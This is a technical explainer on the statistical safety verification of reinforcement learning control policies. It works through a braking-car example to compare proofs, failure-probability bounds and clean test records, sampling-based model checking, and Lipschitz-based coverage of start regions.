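# Verifying the safety of reinforcement learning policies by sampling reachable states

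## The safety question put to a learned policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that takes in a description of the situation and returns an action. The rule is usually a neural network. Engineers train such policies to drive cars, fly drones and manage power grids. A high reward does not show that a policy is safe, and nobody can read the weights of a large network the way an engineer reads a short control program.

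The simplest check is to run the policy from many starting situations and watch whether anything goes wrong. Verification by sampling builds on this check and is used to work out what a finite number of runs can establish about the untested starting situations.

### The closed loop and the reachable set

A state s is a list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. The policy π maps the state to an action, and the transition dynamics f map the state and the action to the next state:

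sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ))

This is a closed loop, because each action changes the state on which the policy bases its next action. A rollout is one run of the loop from a start state s₀, and the horizon T is the number of steps that the safety question covers. If nothing in the loop is random, each start state gives exactly one rollout. Some policies choose their actions at random, as in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), so one start state can lead to several outcomes.

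The safe region is the set of states that the system must never leave, and a rollout fails if it leaves that region at any step up to the horizon. The reachable set Rₜ contains every state in which the system can be at time t, given a set S₀ of possible starts. It grows out of S₀ one step at a time:

R₀ = S₀,  Rₜ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s ∈ Rₜ }

A rollout visits one state in each of these sets. The policy is safe from every starting state exactly when none of the sets R₀ to R_T contains an unsafe state.

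### A car that brakes for an obstacle

For example, suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle. Its state is the gap g to the obstacle and its speed v. The initial values are independent and uniformly distributed, with g between 49 and 69 m and v between 0 and 20 m/s. The policy always brakes at 4 m/s² until the car stops. The safe region is g ≥ 0. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the fastest car needs 50 steps to stop, so a horizon of 50 steps covers every rollout.

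A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from speed v travels v²/8 metres before it stops. The final gap is therefore g − v²/8, and the car crashes when this is negative. (The simulation lets the car roll on through the obstacle, so that the gap can fall below zero.)

Emergency braking is a standard problem in this field. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) uses it with a neural network that has to detect the obstacle first. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses it with the same two state variables and a controller that works from synthetic camera images. The version here has no camera or neural network, which makes it unrealistic, but its true failure probability can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic.

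From 20 m/s the car needs 50 m to stop, so only starts with a gap under 50 m can crash. At the shortest gap, 49 m, the car crashes only if its speed exceeds √392, or about 19.8 m/s. The starts that crash fill one corner of the start region, at most 1 m wide and 0.2 m/s high. The area of this corner, the integral of v²/8 − 49 from v = 19.8 to v = 20, is about 0.1. The whole start region has area 20 × 20 = 400, so the failure probability p is about 0.00025, or one start in 4,000.

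Whether the policy counts as safe depends on the horizon. From the worst start, a gap of 49 m at 20 m/s, the car reaches the obstacle after 4.3 seconds. At 4 seconds it is still a metre short, so the same policy is safe from every start over a horizon of 40 steps. By step 50 all cars have stopped, and the reachable set is the line of final gaps from −1 m to 69 m.

### Three claims about safety

People who call a policy safe may mean any of these:

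- No start state leads to failure. For every s₀ in S₀ and every t up to T, sₜ lies in the safe region.
- Failure has probability at most ε. If someone draws s₀ at random from a stated distribution, the rollout leaves the safe region with probability p ≤ ε. The number ε is the tolerance.
- No failure was found. Someone ran N rollouts, and all of them stayed in the safe region.

For the braking car, the claims that no start leads to failure and that p ≤ 0.0001 are both false, but the claim that p ≤ 0.001 is true. A tester who runs 1,000 random starts will see no crash about 78% of the time, and can then truthfully report finding no failures.

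A proof that covers every start also establishes the other two claims, whatever the distribution. A clean test record supports a bound on p only if the tester drew the starts at random from the stated distribution and allowed for luck. The tester does this by stating a confidence 1−δ, which means that the procedure yields a false claim with probability at most δ. Even a very small bound on p leaves room for an unsafe corner like the one above. The bound also holds only for the stated distribution. If every car arrived at 20 m/s, with the gaps spread as before, one in twenty would crash.

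The field's terms for safety can be confusing. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) write that testers deem a system safe either when adequate exploration finds no failure or when the estimated failure probability is below a threshold. They reserve "formal verification" for proofs that cover all disturbances. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) draw the distinction more explicitly. Their training problem contains constraints on expected cost, marked "empirically satisfied", and a separate constraint that every state in the first K steps be safe, marked "mathematically verified".

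Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) show how much the claims can differ in practice in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They trained a small network, with two layers of 16 neurons, to follow another car on a highway. In 1,000 sampled runs behind a car that braked hard, it never crashed. A verifier then searched all the states that their specification allows and found 11,059 regions in which the network's choice broke the safety condition. Simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car, so the violations were not artefacts of the mathematics.

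Reward is an even weaker guide to safety than a clean test record. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, verified decision-tree policies on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The reward in this task covers the safety requirement completely. Even so, their verifier could not confirm that any policy with near-maximal reward was safe for the full 200 steps, and it confirmed one of them for only 27. The verifier may raise false alarms because it computes an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains the reachable set and is usually larger. The pole therefore does not necessarily fall at step 28.

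The methods for supporting these claims come from different fields. Simulation testing is the oldest, and engineers gave it a statistical basis before neural policies were common. In *Probabilistic approach for validation of advanced driver assistance systems*, Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen (2005) first fix the space of disturbances and a minimum number of samples, then run randomised simulations. Statistical model checking came from computer science, where exploring all of a system's states had come to require too much computation. It simulates the system instead and estimates the error in the result. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version in which the neural network supplies the action at each simulated step. Reachability analysis comes from control theory. It computes the sets Rₜ, which cover the states a system passes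 through as well as its final state. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, now covers sampling and reachability within one framework.

### Why testing single decisions is not enough

Testing a policy one decision at a time, by judging whether its action in a given state is acceptable, takes much less computation than rollouts but can miss crashes. The braking policy would pass this test because it brakes in every state, as a car approaching an obstacle should. Yet it crashes when it starts 49 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. After one second, the car is 31 m away at 16 m/s, which is well inside the safe region, but under this policy it is already certain to hit the obstacle.

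Much of the available software checks a policy only one step at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares verification tools and lists only three that reason over more than one step. It explains that checks over many steps are more demanding because they have to model the environment as well as the network. The survey also notes that a policy can be robust at every single step and still end up in an unsafe state.

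An average over decisions can also mislead because a single wrong decision can cause failure. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives the example of Frozen Lake, a toy problem in which an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. A policy may agree with an expert in every state except one, where it steps into a hole. Its accuracy is almost perfect, but if the route to the goal runs through that state, the agent falls in.

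The deeper difficulty is that the policy's actions affect which states it later reaches. Suppose a policy imitates an expert and makes a mistake with probability e per decision, measured on the states that the expert visits. If it stayed in those states, it would make Te mistakes on average over T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put the worst case at T²e. The first mistake can come at any step, and it may carry the system into states that the expert never visited, where the policy can go on making mistakes until the last step. With e = 0.001 and T = 50, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.05 to as many as 2.5.

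Whether the worst case arises depends largely on how easily the policy's mistakes can be corrected. If a good driver could undo any single mistake within a few steps, and the tester measures e on states the policy itself reaches, the damage grows only in proportion to T. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the damage can be far worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct control problems in which disturbances die out by themselves, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in execution that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the horizon. They also prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid these worst cases. Both results concern imitation. A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually practises on states it has reached itself, which removes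 part of the problem from training, but not from a test that takes its states from elsewhere.

Developers compare self-driving models mainly on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from one recorded frame of human driving. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that the plans of four leading models succeed on 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns. They also tested six models that drove through turns themselves, in simulators reconstructed from real recordings. These models passed 36% of the turns on average, and the best passed 68%, even though the pass rule was more lenient than NAVSIM's. In one of the simulators, the researchers ran every turn from eight slightly different starts. For most models, 23–41% of the turns ended well from some starts and badly from others.

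The interventions make a good case that small heading errors cause the failures. Rotating the car by 4° at the entry to the junction made the models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, while a sideways shift of 5 cm made almost no difference. In a second test, on 71 failed turns, correcting each plan by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2°, allowed about half of the turns to finish cleanly. The same correction with a random sign rescued three. The samples are small, and the harmful direction of rotation differed between models, but it is hard to see another explanation for the contrast. On straight road, the models mostly corrected such errors themselves.

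Single-decision scores carry some information about closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work by a Waymo team in which error on recorded data tracked the closed-loop failure rate as data and computing power grew within one family of network architectures, but the relationship did not hold across different architectures. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats scores on recorded states as proxy evidence, useful because they are easy to compute. A claim about safety over a horizon has to be tested on rollouts rather than single decisions.

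### Safety margin and Lipschitz constant

Besides a pass or a fail, a rollout can yield a safety margin, which measures how far the rollout stayed from leaving the safe region and is negative if it left. Corso and colleagues call the general version robustness and mention the closest approach between two vehicles as a common choice. For the braking car, the gap only shrinks, so the margin is the final gap, m(g, v) = g − v²/8. It ranges from −1 m in the worst corner to 69 m.

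The margin is useful because nearby starts have similar margins. A Lipschitz constant L puts a number on "similar": it bounds how much an output can change per unit change of input, so that for any two starts x and y

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. One more metre of initial gap adds one metre to the margin. One more metre per second of speed takes away about v/4 metres, which is at most 5 within the start region. With ordinary straight-line distance in the plane of g and v, this gives L = √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1. (The distance mixes metres with metres per second, so the value of L depends on the choice of units.)

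A single rollout can now rule out crashes from nearby starts too. The start at 59 m and 10 m/s ends with a margin of 46.5 m, and since 46.5 / 5.1 ≈ 9.1, no start within a distance of 9.1 can crash. The start at 50 m and 19.9 m/s also ends safely, but its margin is only half a metre, so it rules out crashes only within a distance of about 0.1.

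## Counting failures over sampled runs

The basic check ignores the safety margin. It keeps one fact about each rollout, whether it left the safe region, and goes as follows:

1. Fix the policy, the horizon, the safe region and the distribution of start states. Choose the number of runs n and the confidence 1−δ.
2. Draw n start states independently from the distribution.
3. Run the policy from each start to the end of the horizon. Record a 1 if the rollout left the safe region at any step, and a 0 otherwise.
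4. Add up the records to get the number of failures k.
5. Report an upper bound on the failure probability p, calculated from n, k and δ.

If the policy or the environment behaves randomly, the tester samples the noise as well as the initial state. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) defines a scenario as an initial state together with the whole sequence of disturbances that will act on the system. The failure probability is then the chance that a random scenario ends in failure, and the rest of the check stays the same.

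The records are like tosses of a biased coin that lands on "failure" with probability p. Step 5 works out how large p could be, given the records.

### When no run fails

A single run stays safe with probability 1−p. The runs are independent, so all n of them stay safe with probability (1−p)ⁿ. After a clean record, the tester rules out every value of p that would have made such a record less likely than δ. The largest value that survives solves (1−p)ⁿ = δ, which gives the zero-failure bound:

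p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and its natural logarithm is almost exactly −3. For large n the bound is therefore close to 3/n.

The claim is false only if p exceeds the bound, and in that case a clean record had a probability below δ. The 95% is not the probability that this particular policy meets the bound, which would depend on what the tester believed beforehand. (With a uniform prior on p, Bayes' theorem happens to give almost the same number.)

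The braking car has a 78% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a crash (0.99975¹⁰⁰⁰). If so, the tester reports with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.3%. This bound is correct, but it is about twelve times the real p, and the policy still crashes from one corner of the start region. The tester would get a false bound for this car only after about 12,000 runs without a crash, which has a 5% chance of happening.

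Solving for n gives the number of clean runs that a tolerance ε requires, n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−ε). The time per run depends on the system. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) ran their policies on a physical cart-pole for 20 seconds per run (1,000 steps at 50 steps per second). Simulation is usually faster. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) measured 0.32–0.46 milliseconds per decision for a learned controller on one processor core. Their test episodes last up to 100 decisions, so a full episode takes about 0.04 seconds of controller time. Simulating the physics takes additional time, so the last column of the table is a lower limit.

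| Tolerance ε | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence | Physical test, 20 s per run | Controller time on one core, 0.04 s per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 1.7 hours | 12 seconds |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 17 hours | 2 minutes |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | 1.9 years | 33 hours |

The physical times also exclude resetting the equipment between runs. Simulated runs are independent, so they can run in parallel, and 1,000 cores would cut the 33 hours to two minutes. The conventional controller that Clement and colleagues compare with theirs is slower. It solves an optimisation problem at every step and averages 12–35 milliseconds per decision, depending on the task. Its decisions for three million full episodes would take between six weeks and four months on one core.

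The required number of runs does not depend on how many variables describe the state, because the derivation uses only the list of passes and failures, in which each entry is a failure with probability p. By contrast, a grid with ten values per variable has 100 points for the braking car but a trillion for a quadrotor drone with twelve state variables. Curcio and colleagues tested such a quadrotor at the same tolerance and confidence as the cart-pole, which has four state variables. A larger system may still take longer to simulate, and a larger network longer to evaluate. The bound limits the total probability of the failing start states but does not show where they are.

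### When some runs fail

A failure or two does not make the test worthless. If k of the n runs fail, the tester asks which values of p would make so few failures implausible. The exact binomial bound is the largest e that satisfies

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) eʲ (1−e)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≥ δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the failure probability were e. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, call this calculation binomial tail inversion. For k = 0 the sum has a single term, (1−e)ⁿ, and the zero-failure bound comes back. For larger k there is no such simple formula, but the sum falls steadily as e rises, so a computer finds the answer by repeated halving.

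With 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, the bounds are:

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Observed failure rate | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

The braking car produces exactly one crash in about a fifth of such tests. The tester then reports 0.47%, which is also true.

Extra runs tighten the bound more slowly once failures appear. Doubling the number of runs halves the bound if none of them fail, but when failures keep occurring, the gap between the bound and the true p shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving the gap takes four times as many runs. Dietrich and colleagues observed about this rate in a benchmark where a car has to brake behind another. They use this rate as the baseline for importance sampling, which draws more samples where failures are likely.

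Many papers use a different formula, Hoeffding's inequality. It applies to the average of any n independent quantities between 0 and 1, and for a failure rate it gives

p ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

This bound is easy to calculate and always valid, but it is very loose when failures are rare. After 1,000 clean runs it is 3.9%, thirteen times the exact zero-failure bound. Supporting a tolerance of 0.001 takes about 1.5 million clean runs instead of 2,995. In general, a tolerance of ε takes about 1/(2ε) times as many clean runs as the exact bound requires.

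Hoeffding's bound is loose for rare failures because it ignores the variance. A record that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1−p), which is largest when p is 0.5. Hoeffding's margin of error doesn't depend on the results, so it has to be wide enough for that case, where the standard deviation is 0.5 per run. If p is 0.001, the standard deviation is only about 0.03, and the observed failure rate is usually much closer to the true one. Bernstein inequalities take the variance into account. The empirical version that Dietrich and colleagues build on estimates the variance from the sample, and after 1,000 runs without a failure it gives an upper bound of 0.86%. That is much tighter than Hoeffding's bound but still almost three times the exact binomial bound. For plain counts of failures, there is little reason to use anything except the binomial bound.

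Hoeffding's inequality is more useful when the recorded quantity is a fraction, as in Clement and colleagues' tests of a neural network controller. The network proposes a sequence of actions, and a filter applies it only if a prediction with the system's equations satisfies all constraints and its cost is only slightly higher than that of a stored backup plan. Otherwise the filter applies the backup. Clement and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe if the equations are right, and they use statistics to estimate how often the filter applies the network's proposals. For each fixed policy, they ran 3,000 episodes from new starts and recorded the fraction of proposals applied, along with a measure of how far the cost differed from the conventional controller's. The bounds on these two quantities share a δ of 0.05, which gives a margin of √(ln(2/0.05)/6,000), or 0.0248. For a robot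 arm reaching into a shelf, the filter applied 97.2% of the proposals on average, and they certify an expected rate of at least 94.3% for each policy.

A margin of 2.5 percentage points does little harm there, but it would be much too wide for failure rates. Without the filter, the learned policies violated constraints in 0.6–7.0% of episodes, and the margin is about four times the lower figure. With the filter, no episode had a violation. For a single policy's 3,000 episodes without a violation, the zero-failure bound would limit the failure probability to 0.1%, whereas Hoeffding's would limit it only to 2.2%.

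### Statistical model checking of neural policies

Statistical model checking applies the same counting to any property that a program can decide from a single run, such as "reaches the goal without a crash". Estimating the probability of the property then amounts to estimating a binomial proportion, as Dengler, Budde and colleagues (2025) write in *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*. The result is usually an interval that contains the true value in, say, 95% of cases, which can require far more runs than an upper bound. A tester needs 2,995 clean runs to show that the braking car's failure probability is at most 0.001, but about 1.5 million to estimate that probability to within a tenth of its value. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, call the number of samples that a tight interval needs for rare events "unfeasible".

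A neural network policy can in principle be checked like any other, since the checker uses only the network's actions and not its weights. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* notes that the established version, deep statistical model checking, requires a formal and executable model of the decision problem. Someone has to write that model in a language the checking software supports. *SMC-ES* needs only a simulator, which makes it easier to apply to existing benchmarks.

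In *SMC-ES*, Curcio and colleagues first tested policies that other people had trained. They took the official policies for four simulated walking robots from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection, and asked whether the robot ever entered a state that the benchmark defines as unhealthy, such as a fall. Tolerance and δ were both 1%. Only 6 of the 25 policies passed:

| Robot | Policies tested | Policies that passed |
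|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 4 | 0 |
| Ant | 7 | 1 |
| Walker2d | 7 | 1 |
| Hopper | 7 | 4 |

All of these policies had received a reward bonus for staying healthy during training. The test shows that each of the 19 has at least one scenario in which the robot gets into an unhealthy state, but it does not show that they fail more than 1% of the time. A policy passes only if the procedure finds no failure at all, which the authors say takes well over 1,000 consecutive clean runs. The zero-failure formula gives 459 at these settings. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs has a tenth of the tolerated failure rate, yet it would fail a test of 1,000 runs 63% of the time.

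The test then becomes part of a training loop. An evolutionary algorithm, which tries random changes to the network's weights and moves towards those that work, first finds a policy that is safe on a small set of scenarios. The checker then draws new scenarios and tests the policy on them. If the policy fails on any, those scenarios join the training set and the search resumes. A run also counts as a failure if its total reward falls below a stated minimum, so the final certificate covers performance as well as safety. For the humanoid, the certified minimum was 12,240, which is higher than the average rewards the paper lists for ten other learning methods. With 1% noise on the sensors and motors, it was about 10,978. The process took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or roughly 10,900 hours of processor time, whereas the conventional methods needed between 5 and 20 hours on a single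 graphics processor. Most of the difference probably comes from the evolutionary search, which is known to be inefficient, rather than the checking.

The humanoid policy's certificate establishes, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of scenarios end in a fall or a low reward. This does not support the paper's claim that the policy guarantees the robot "never falls regardless of its initial state". The car that brakes too late for one corner of its start region would pass the same test about three times out of four.

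In their later study, Curcio and colleagues used the loop to enlarge the region of safe starts. They began with an ellipsoid for which control theory guarantees safety under a simplified model. Whenever a policy passed the test, they stretched the ellipsoid along one axis, retrained and tested again. The final regions were 6 times as large as the original for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor. On the original regions, four policies trained by reinforcement learning, three of them with some safety measure added, failed in 2.6–13.7% of cart-pole runs and 5.3–47.6% of quadrotor runs, although all had converged to similar rewards. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because only its policies could learn from the failures that the checker found. Still, failure rates this high are easy to detect without a refined bound.

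### Stopping early and looking too often

If the tester plans to claim p ≤ ε only after n runs without a failure, stopping at the first failure doesn't make a false claim more likely, because that failure already rules out the claim. Stopping then also rejects bad policies in few runs. The first failure takes 1/p runs on average, which is about seven for the cart-pole policy that failed 13.7% of the time.

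Stopping early to accept a policy takes more care. The classic method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester chooses an unacceptable failure probability, say 0.001, and a good one, say 0.0001. After every run, the tester divides the probability of the results so far under the first value by their probability under the second. A clean run multiplies this ratio by about 0.9991, and a failure multiplies it by 10. The tester accepts the policy once the ratio falls to 0.05 and rejects it once the ratio reaches 20.

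If p is 0.001 or more, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 0.05, however long the test goes on, so the tester may look at the results after every run. With no failures, acceptance takes 3,327 runs, compared with 2,995 under the fixed plan. Each failure postpones acceptance by about 2,560 runs, whereas under the fixed plan a single failure would have ended the test without a claim. Two failures in the first 1,000 runs are enough for rejection.

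The ordinary bounds do not allow such looks, because they assume that the tester chose n before the first run. For example, a tester might want to claim that a policy's failure probability is at most 0.001 when it is actually just above that. There is a 5% chance that the first 2,995 runs contain no failures, in which case the tester makes the false claim. Otherwise, the tester continues to about 4,740 runs, where the binomial bound permits the claim with one failure, and then, if needed, to about 6,300, where it permits two. Each look on its own is a correct test at 95% confidence, but the chance that at least one of the three produces the false claim is 9.4%, and it rises with further looks.

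A simple remedy is to decide the number of looks in advance and divide δ among them. Clement and colleagues plot their bounds against the number of episodes and state that the 95% holds at each sample size separately, not over the whole curve at once. It therefore does not apply to a point that a reader picks because it is the most favourable on the curve.

Testing many policies has the same effect as looking many times. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a policy during training, and all of them fail slightly more often than the tolerance allows. If the developer tests each on its own new starts at 95% confidence, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Testing each version with δ/20 restores the guarantee. For a tolerance of 0.001, this roughly doubles the number of runs per version, from 2,995 to 5,989. The versions can share the same starts if the developer fixed all 20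 versions before drawing any starts.

### Why retraining calls for new starts

The formula (1−p)ⁿ assumes that the starts are independent of the policy. Retraining on the failures breaks this assumption. Suppose a test of the braking car with 3,000 starts finds one crash, from 49.1 m at 19.95 m/s. The developer adds this start to the training data, and the new policy swerves there. It now passes all 3,000 starts, so the formula gives a bound of 0.1% on p. But the developer ensured this result by training on the one start that had failed, and the others had already passed. Even a policy that had memorised the right actions for these 3,000 starts and crashed everywhere else would get the same bound.

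A developer can guard against this by using each set of starts for only one test. In both training loops described above, the failures go into the training set and the checker draws fresh scenarios for the next round. Curcio and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the final policy that passes the new test.

These loops test one candidate after another at the same δ until one passes, so the risk of accepting an unsafe policy grows with each round. If r unsafe candidates are tested and each passes with probability δ, the loop returns an unsafe policy with probability up to about rδ. The proof in *SMC-ES* covers only the last test, but in practice its tests are long enough to keep the total risk small. A policy that fails 1% of the time gets through 1,000 runs without a failure with probability about 0.00004, so the total would stay below 1% even after 200 rounds. A test of 459 runs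 would have no such margin, but its user could halve δ at every round, including the first. This keeps the total below the original δ and adds only about 69 runs to each successive test.

Any other change to the network also creates a new policy. Engineers often shrink a trained network to fit on a small chip, for instance by removing connections or storing the weights with fewer digits. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, point out that this invalidates any guarantee the original had, because the smaller network may act differently. They instead train tiny networks from the outset, with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons each, and test them in the form in which they will run. The policies they put on a microcontroller take up 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes. Engineers who compress a larger network can still get a guarantee for the result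 by testing it on new starts, which takes 299 runs without a failure for a tolerance of 0.01.

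## The gaps between sampled states

Counting failures gives the same result for a car that stops 46 m short of the obstacle and one that stops half a metre short. A check that also uses the safety margin can support conclusions about the starting states between the samples, and in favourable cases it proves that all of them are safe.

### From one safe start to a whole region

In the braking example, a rollout with margin m ruled out crashes from every start less than m/L away from its own. The same holds for any system whose margin has Lipschitz constant L, because moving the start from x to y lowers the margin by at most L · ‖x − y‖.

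To prove a whole region safe, the tester has to place starts densely enough that these neighbourhoods leave no holes. Let ρ be the covering radius, the largest distance from any point of the region to the nearest sampled start. If every sampled margin exceeds Lρ, the whole region is safe. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument as a general theorem for systems without randomness. The conclusion needs no tolerance, and with a grid of starts it needs no confidence either. With random starts it holds only with a stated confidence, because an unlucky sample may leave a large hole.

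No such proof exists for the braking car as defined, because it crashes from one corner of its start region. Capping the initial speed at 19.5 m/s removes that corner. The smallest margin is then 49 − 19.5²/8, or about 1.5 m, and L falls to 4.98, so ρ can be at most 0.295. If the tester divides the region into square cells and starts one car at the centre of each, the corners of the cells are the points farthest from any start, so the cells can be up to 0.417 on a side. This gives 48 gaps times 47 speeds, or 2,256 starts.

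Most of these starts are unnecessary, because the plan uses the smallest margin everywhere although most cars stop with tens of metres to spare. The tester could instead begin with one large cell and split it into four whenever the margin at its centre is too small to cover its corners. This procedure finishes after 17 rollouts for the capped region, with small cells only near the corner where cars barely stop in time. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) applies a related idea to neural controllers. Its tool, DeepNNC, uses L to bound how low the output could fall between neighbouring samples, and places the next sample where that bound is lowest.

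Sometimes the tester also knows that the system is monotonic. For the braking car, this means that a larger gap or a lower speed always increases the margin, so a single safe rollout from 49 m at 19.5 m/s proves the whole capped region safe. Samari and colleagues note that monotonicity can remove the need for L in some systems. However, ordinary training doesn't ensure that a neural policy is monotonic.

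### Covering number, dispersion and discrepancy

The covering number of a region is the smallest number of balls of radius ρ that together contain it. It measures the region's size at that resolution and does not depend on any sample. A ball of radius 0.295 has an area of 0.274 and the capped region has an area of 390, so a covering radius of 0.295 requires at least 1,425 starts. The grid shows that 2,256 are enough.

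Dispersion measures the largest empty space in a particular sample S. Janson, Ichter and Pavone (2015), in *Deterministic Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, define it as the radius of the largest ball, centred in the region X, that contains no sampled point:

D(S) = max over x in X of ( min over s in S of ‖x − s‖ )

This is the covering radius ρ under another name, so it is the number that matters for a proof.

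Discrepancy measures how evenly the points are spread. It is the largest difference, over all boxes aligned with the axes, between the fraction of points inside a box and the box's share of the total volume. It matters more for estimating averages, such as a failure probability, than for proving that no start fails. A large empty box makes the discrepancy large, so a sample with low discrepancy cannot have large holes. *Improving Efficiency of Sampling-based Motion Planning via Message-Passing Monte Carlo* (2024) uses this relation to turn low discrepancy into a guarantee for path planning. However, a sample without large holes does not necessarily have low discrepancy. A 48-by-48 grid has no large holes, but a thin box around one of its rows contains 1/48 of the points and almost no area.

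In a unit cube with d dimensions, a centred grid of n points has a dispersion of (√d/2) · n^(−1/d). The Halton sequence, a standard low-discrepancy sequence, achieves the same rate without aligning its points in rows, and the tester can extend it one point at a time. Independent random points have a larger dispersion, by a factor that grows like (log n)^(1/d). In two dimensions, the best arrangement is a triangular lattice, which would need about 1,720 starts for the capped region, ignoring the edges.

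Random sampling can leave gaps in important places. With 2,256 random starts in the capped region, there is a 67% chance that none lies within 0.295 of the most dangerous corner. With ten times as many, there is still about a 7% chance that at least one of the four corners has no start within that distance.

Janson and colleagues compared low-dispersion and random sampling on path-planning problems with two to eight dimensions. For the same number of points, low-dispersion sampling did at least as well and sometimes much better. Grids can fail when a whole row lines up with the edge of an obstacle, but randomly rotating and shifting the grid avoids this and keeps the dispersion low. Grids are still unsuitable for the binomial bounds on p, which require independent starts.

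### Growth with dimension

Halving the covering radius takes about 2^d times as many starts, which is four times as many for the car but 4,096 times as many for a quadrotor with twelve state variables. The table assumes that the tester keeps 48 points per axis and that each run takes 0.04 seconds of controller time, the figure used earlier for a learned controller.

| State variables | Starts with 48 per axis | Controller time on one core |
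|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,304 | 1.5 minutes |
| 4 | 5.3 million | 2.5 days |
| 6 | 12 billion | 15 years |
| 12 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 190 billion years |

The counts in the last rows are still too low. In twelve dimensions the corner of a cell is farther from its centre, so keeping the same covering radius would take 118 points per axis, or about 7 × 10²⁴ starts. Better arrangements than a grid need fewer starts, but the number still grows exponentially with dimension. Adaptive splitting helps when small margins occur only in a small part of the region, though halving a twelve-dimensional cell along every axis produces 4,096 new cells.

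Zhang and colleagues had this problem with a model of an aeroplane that has twelve state variables. Six vary at the start, each between 0 and 1. For their case study they restricted each of the six to the range from 0.9 to 1, which leaves one millionth of the original volume. DeepNNC found the controller unsafe there, which is enough to refute a claim that it is safe across the whole original region. A "safe" result would have left almost all of that region unchecked.

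### How L grows over the horizon

The car's L came from a formula for the final gap. For most systems nobody has such a formula, and the tester has to build L from a bound on a single step. Suppose the next state changes by at most L_s per unit change of state and by at most L_a per unit change of action, and that the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π. Two trajectories that are a distance z apart then receive actions that differ by at most L_π z. After one step they are at most (L_s + L_a L_π) z apart, and after T steps at most

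(L_s + L_a L_π)ᵀ · z

If the distance between two runs can grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, it can grow about 13,800-fold in 100 steps. A margin of one metre at the end then rules out failure only for starts within 0.07 mm of the sampled one. If the factor is below 1, the distance shrinks with each step and a long horizon is not a problem.

The bound is often far too large because it assumes that every step stretches the difference in the worst direction. One step of the braking car stretches differences by a factor of at most 1.051, which gives a bound of 12.2 over 50 steps, but the true L is about 5. A tester who used 12.2 for the capped region would need about 13,600 starts instead of 2,256.

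For some learned policies, however, tiny differences in the state do grow exponentially. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) trained policies with three common algorithms and measured this growth. Differences grew exponentially on average in all four tasks with a simulated walker or cheetah. In one walking task, changing the torso's initial angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different behaviour after 50 steps. On simpler tasks such as balancing a pole, two of the algorithms produced stable policies, while the third produced mildly chaotic ones. When the robots took no actions, differences did not grow exponentially in any task, so the policies caused the instability.

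These experiments measured states and rewards rather than safety margins. A walker may settle into a different gait and still never fall, so its safety margin may vary much less than its state. But this doesn't help a tester who derives L from distances between states.

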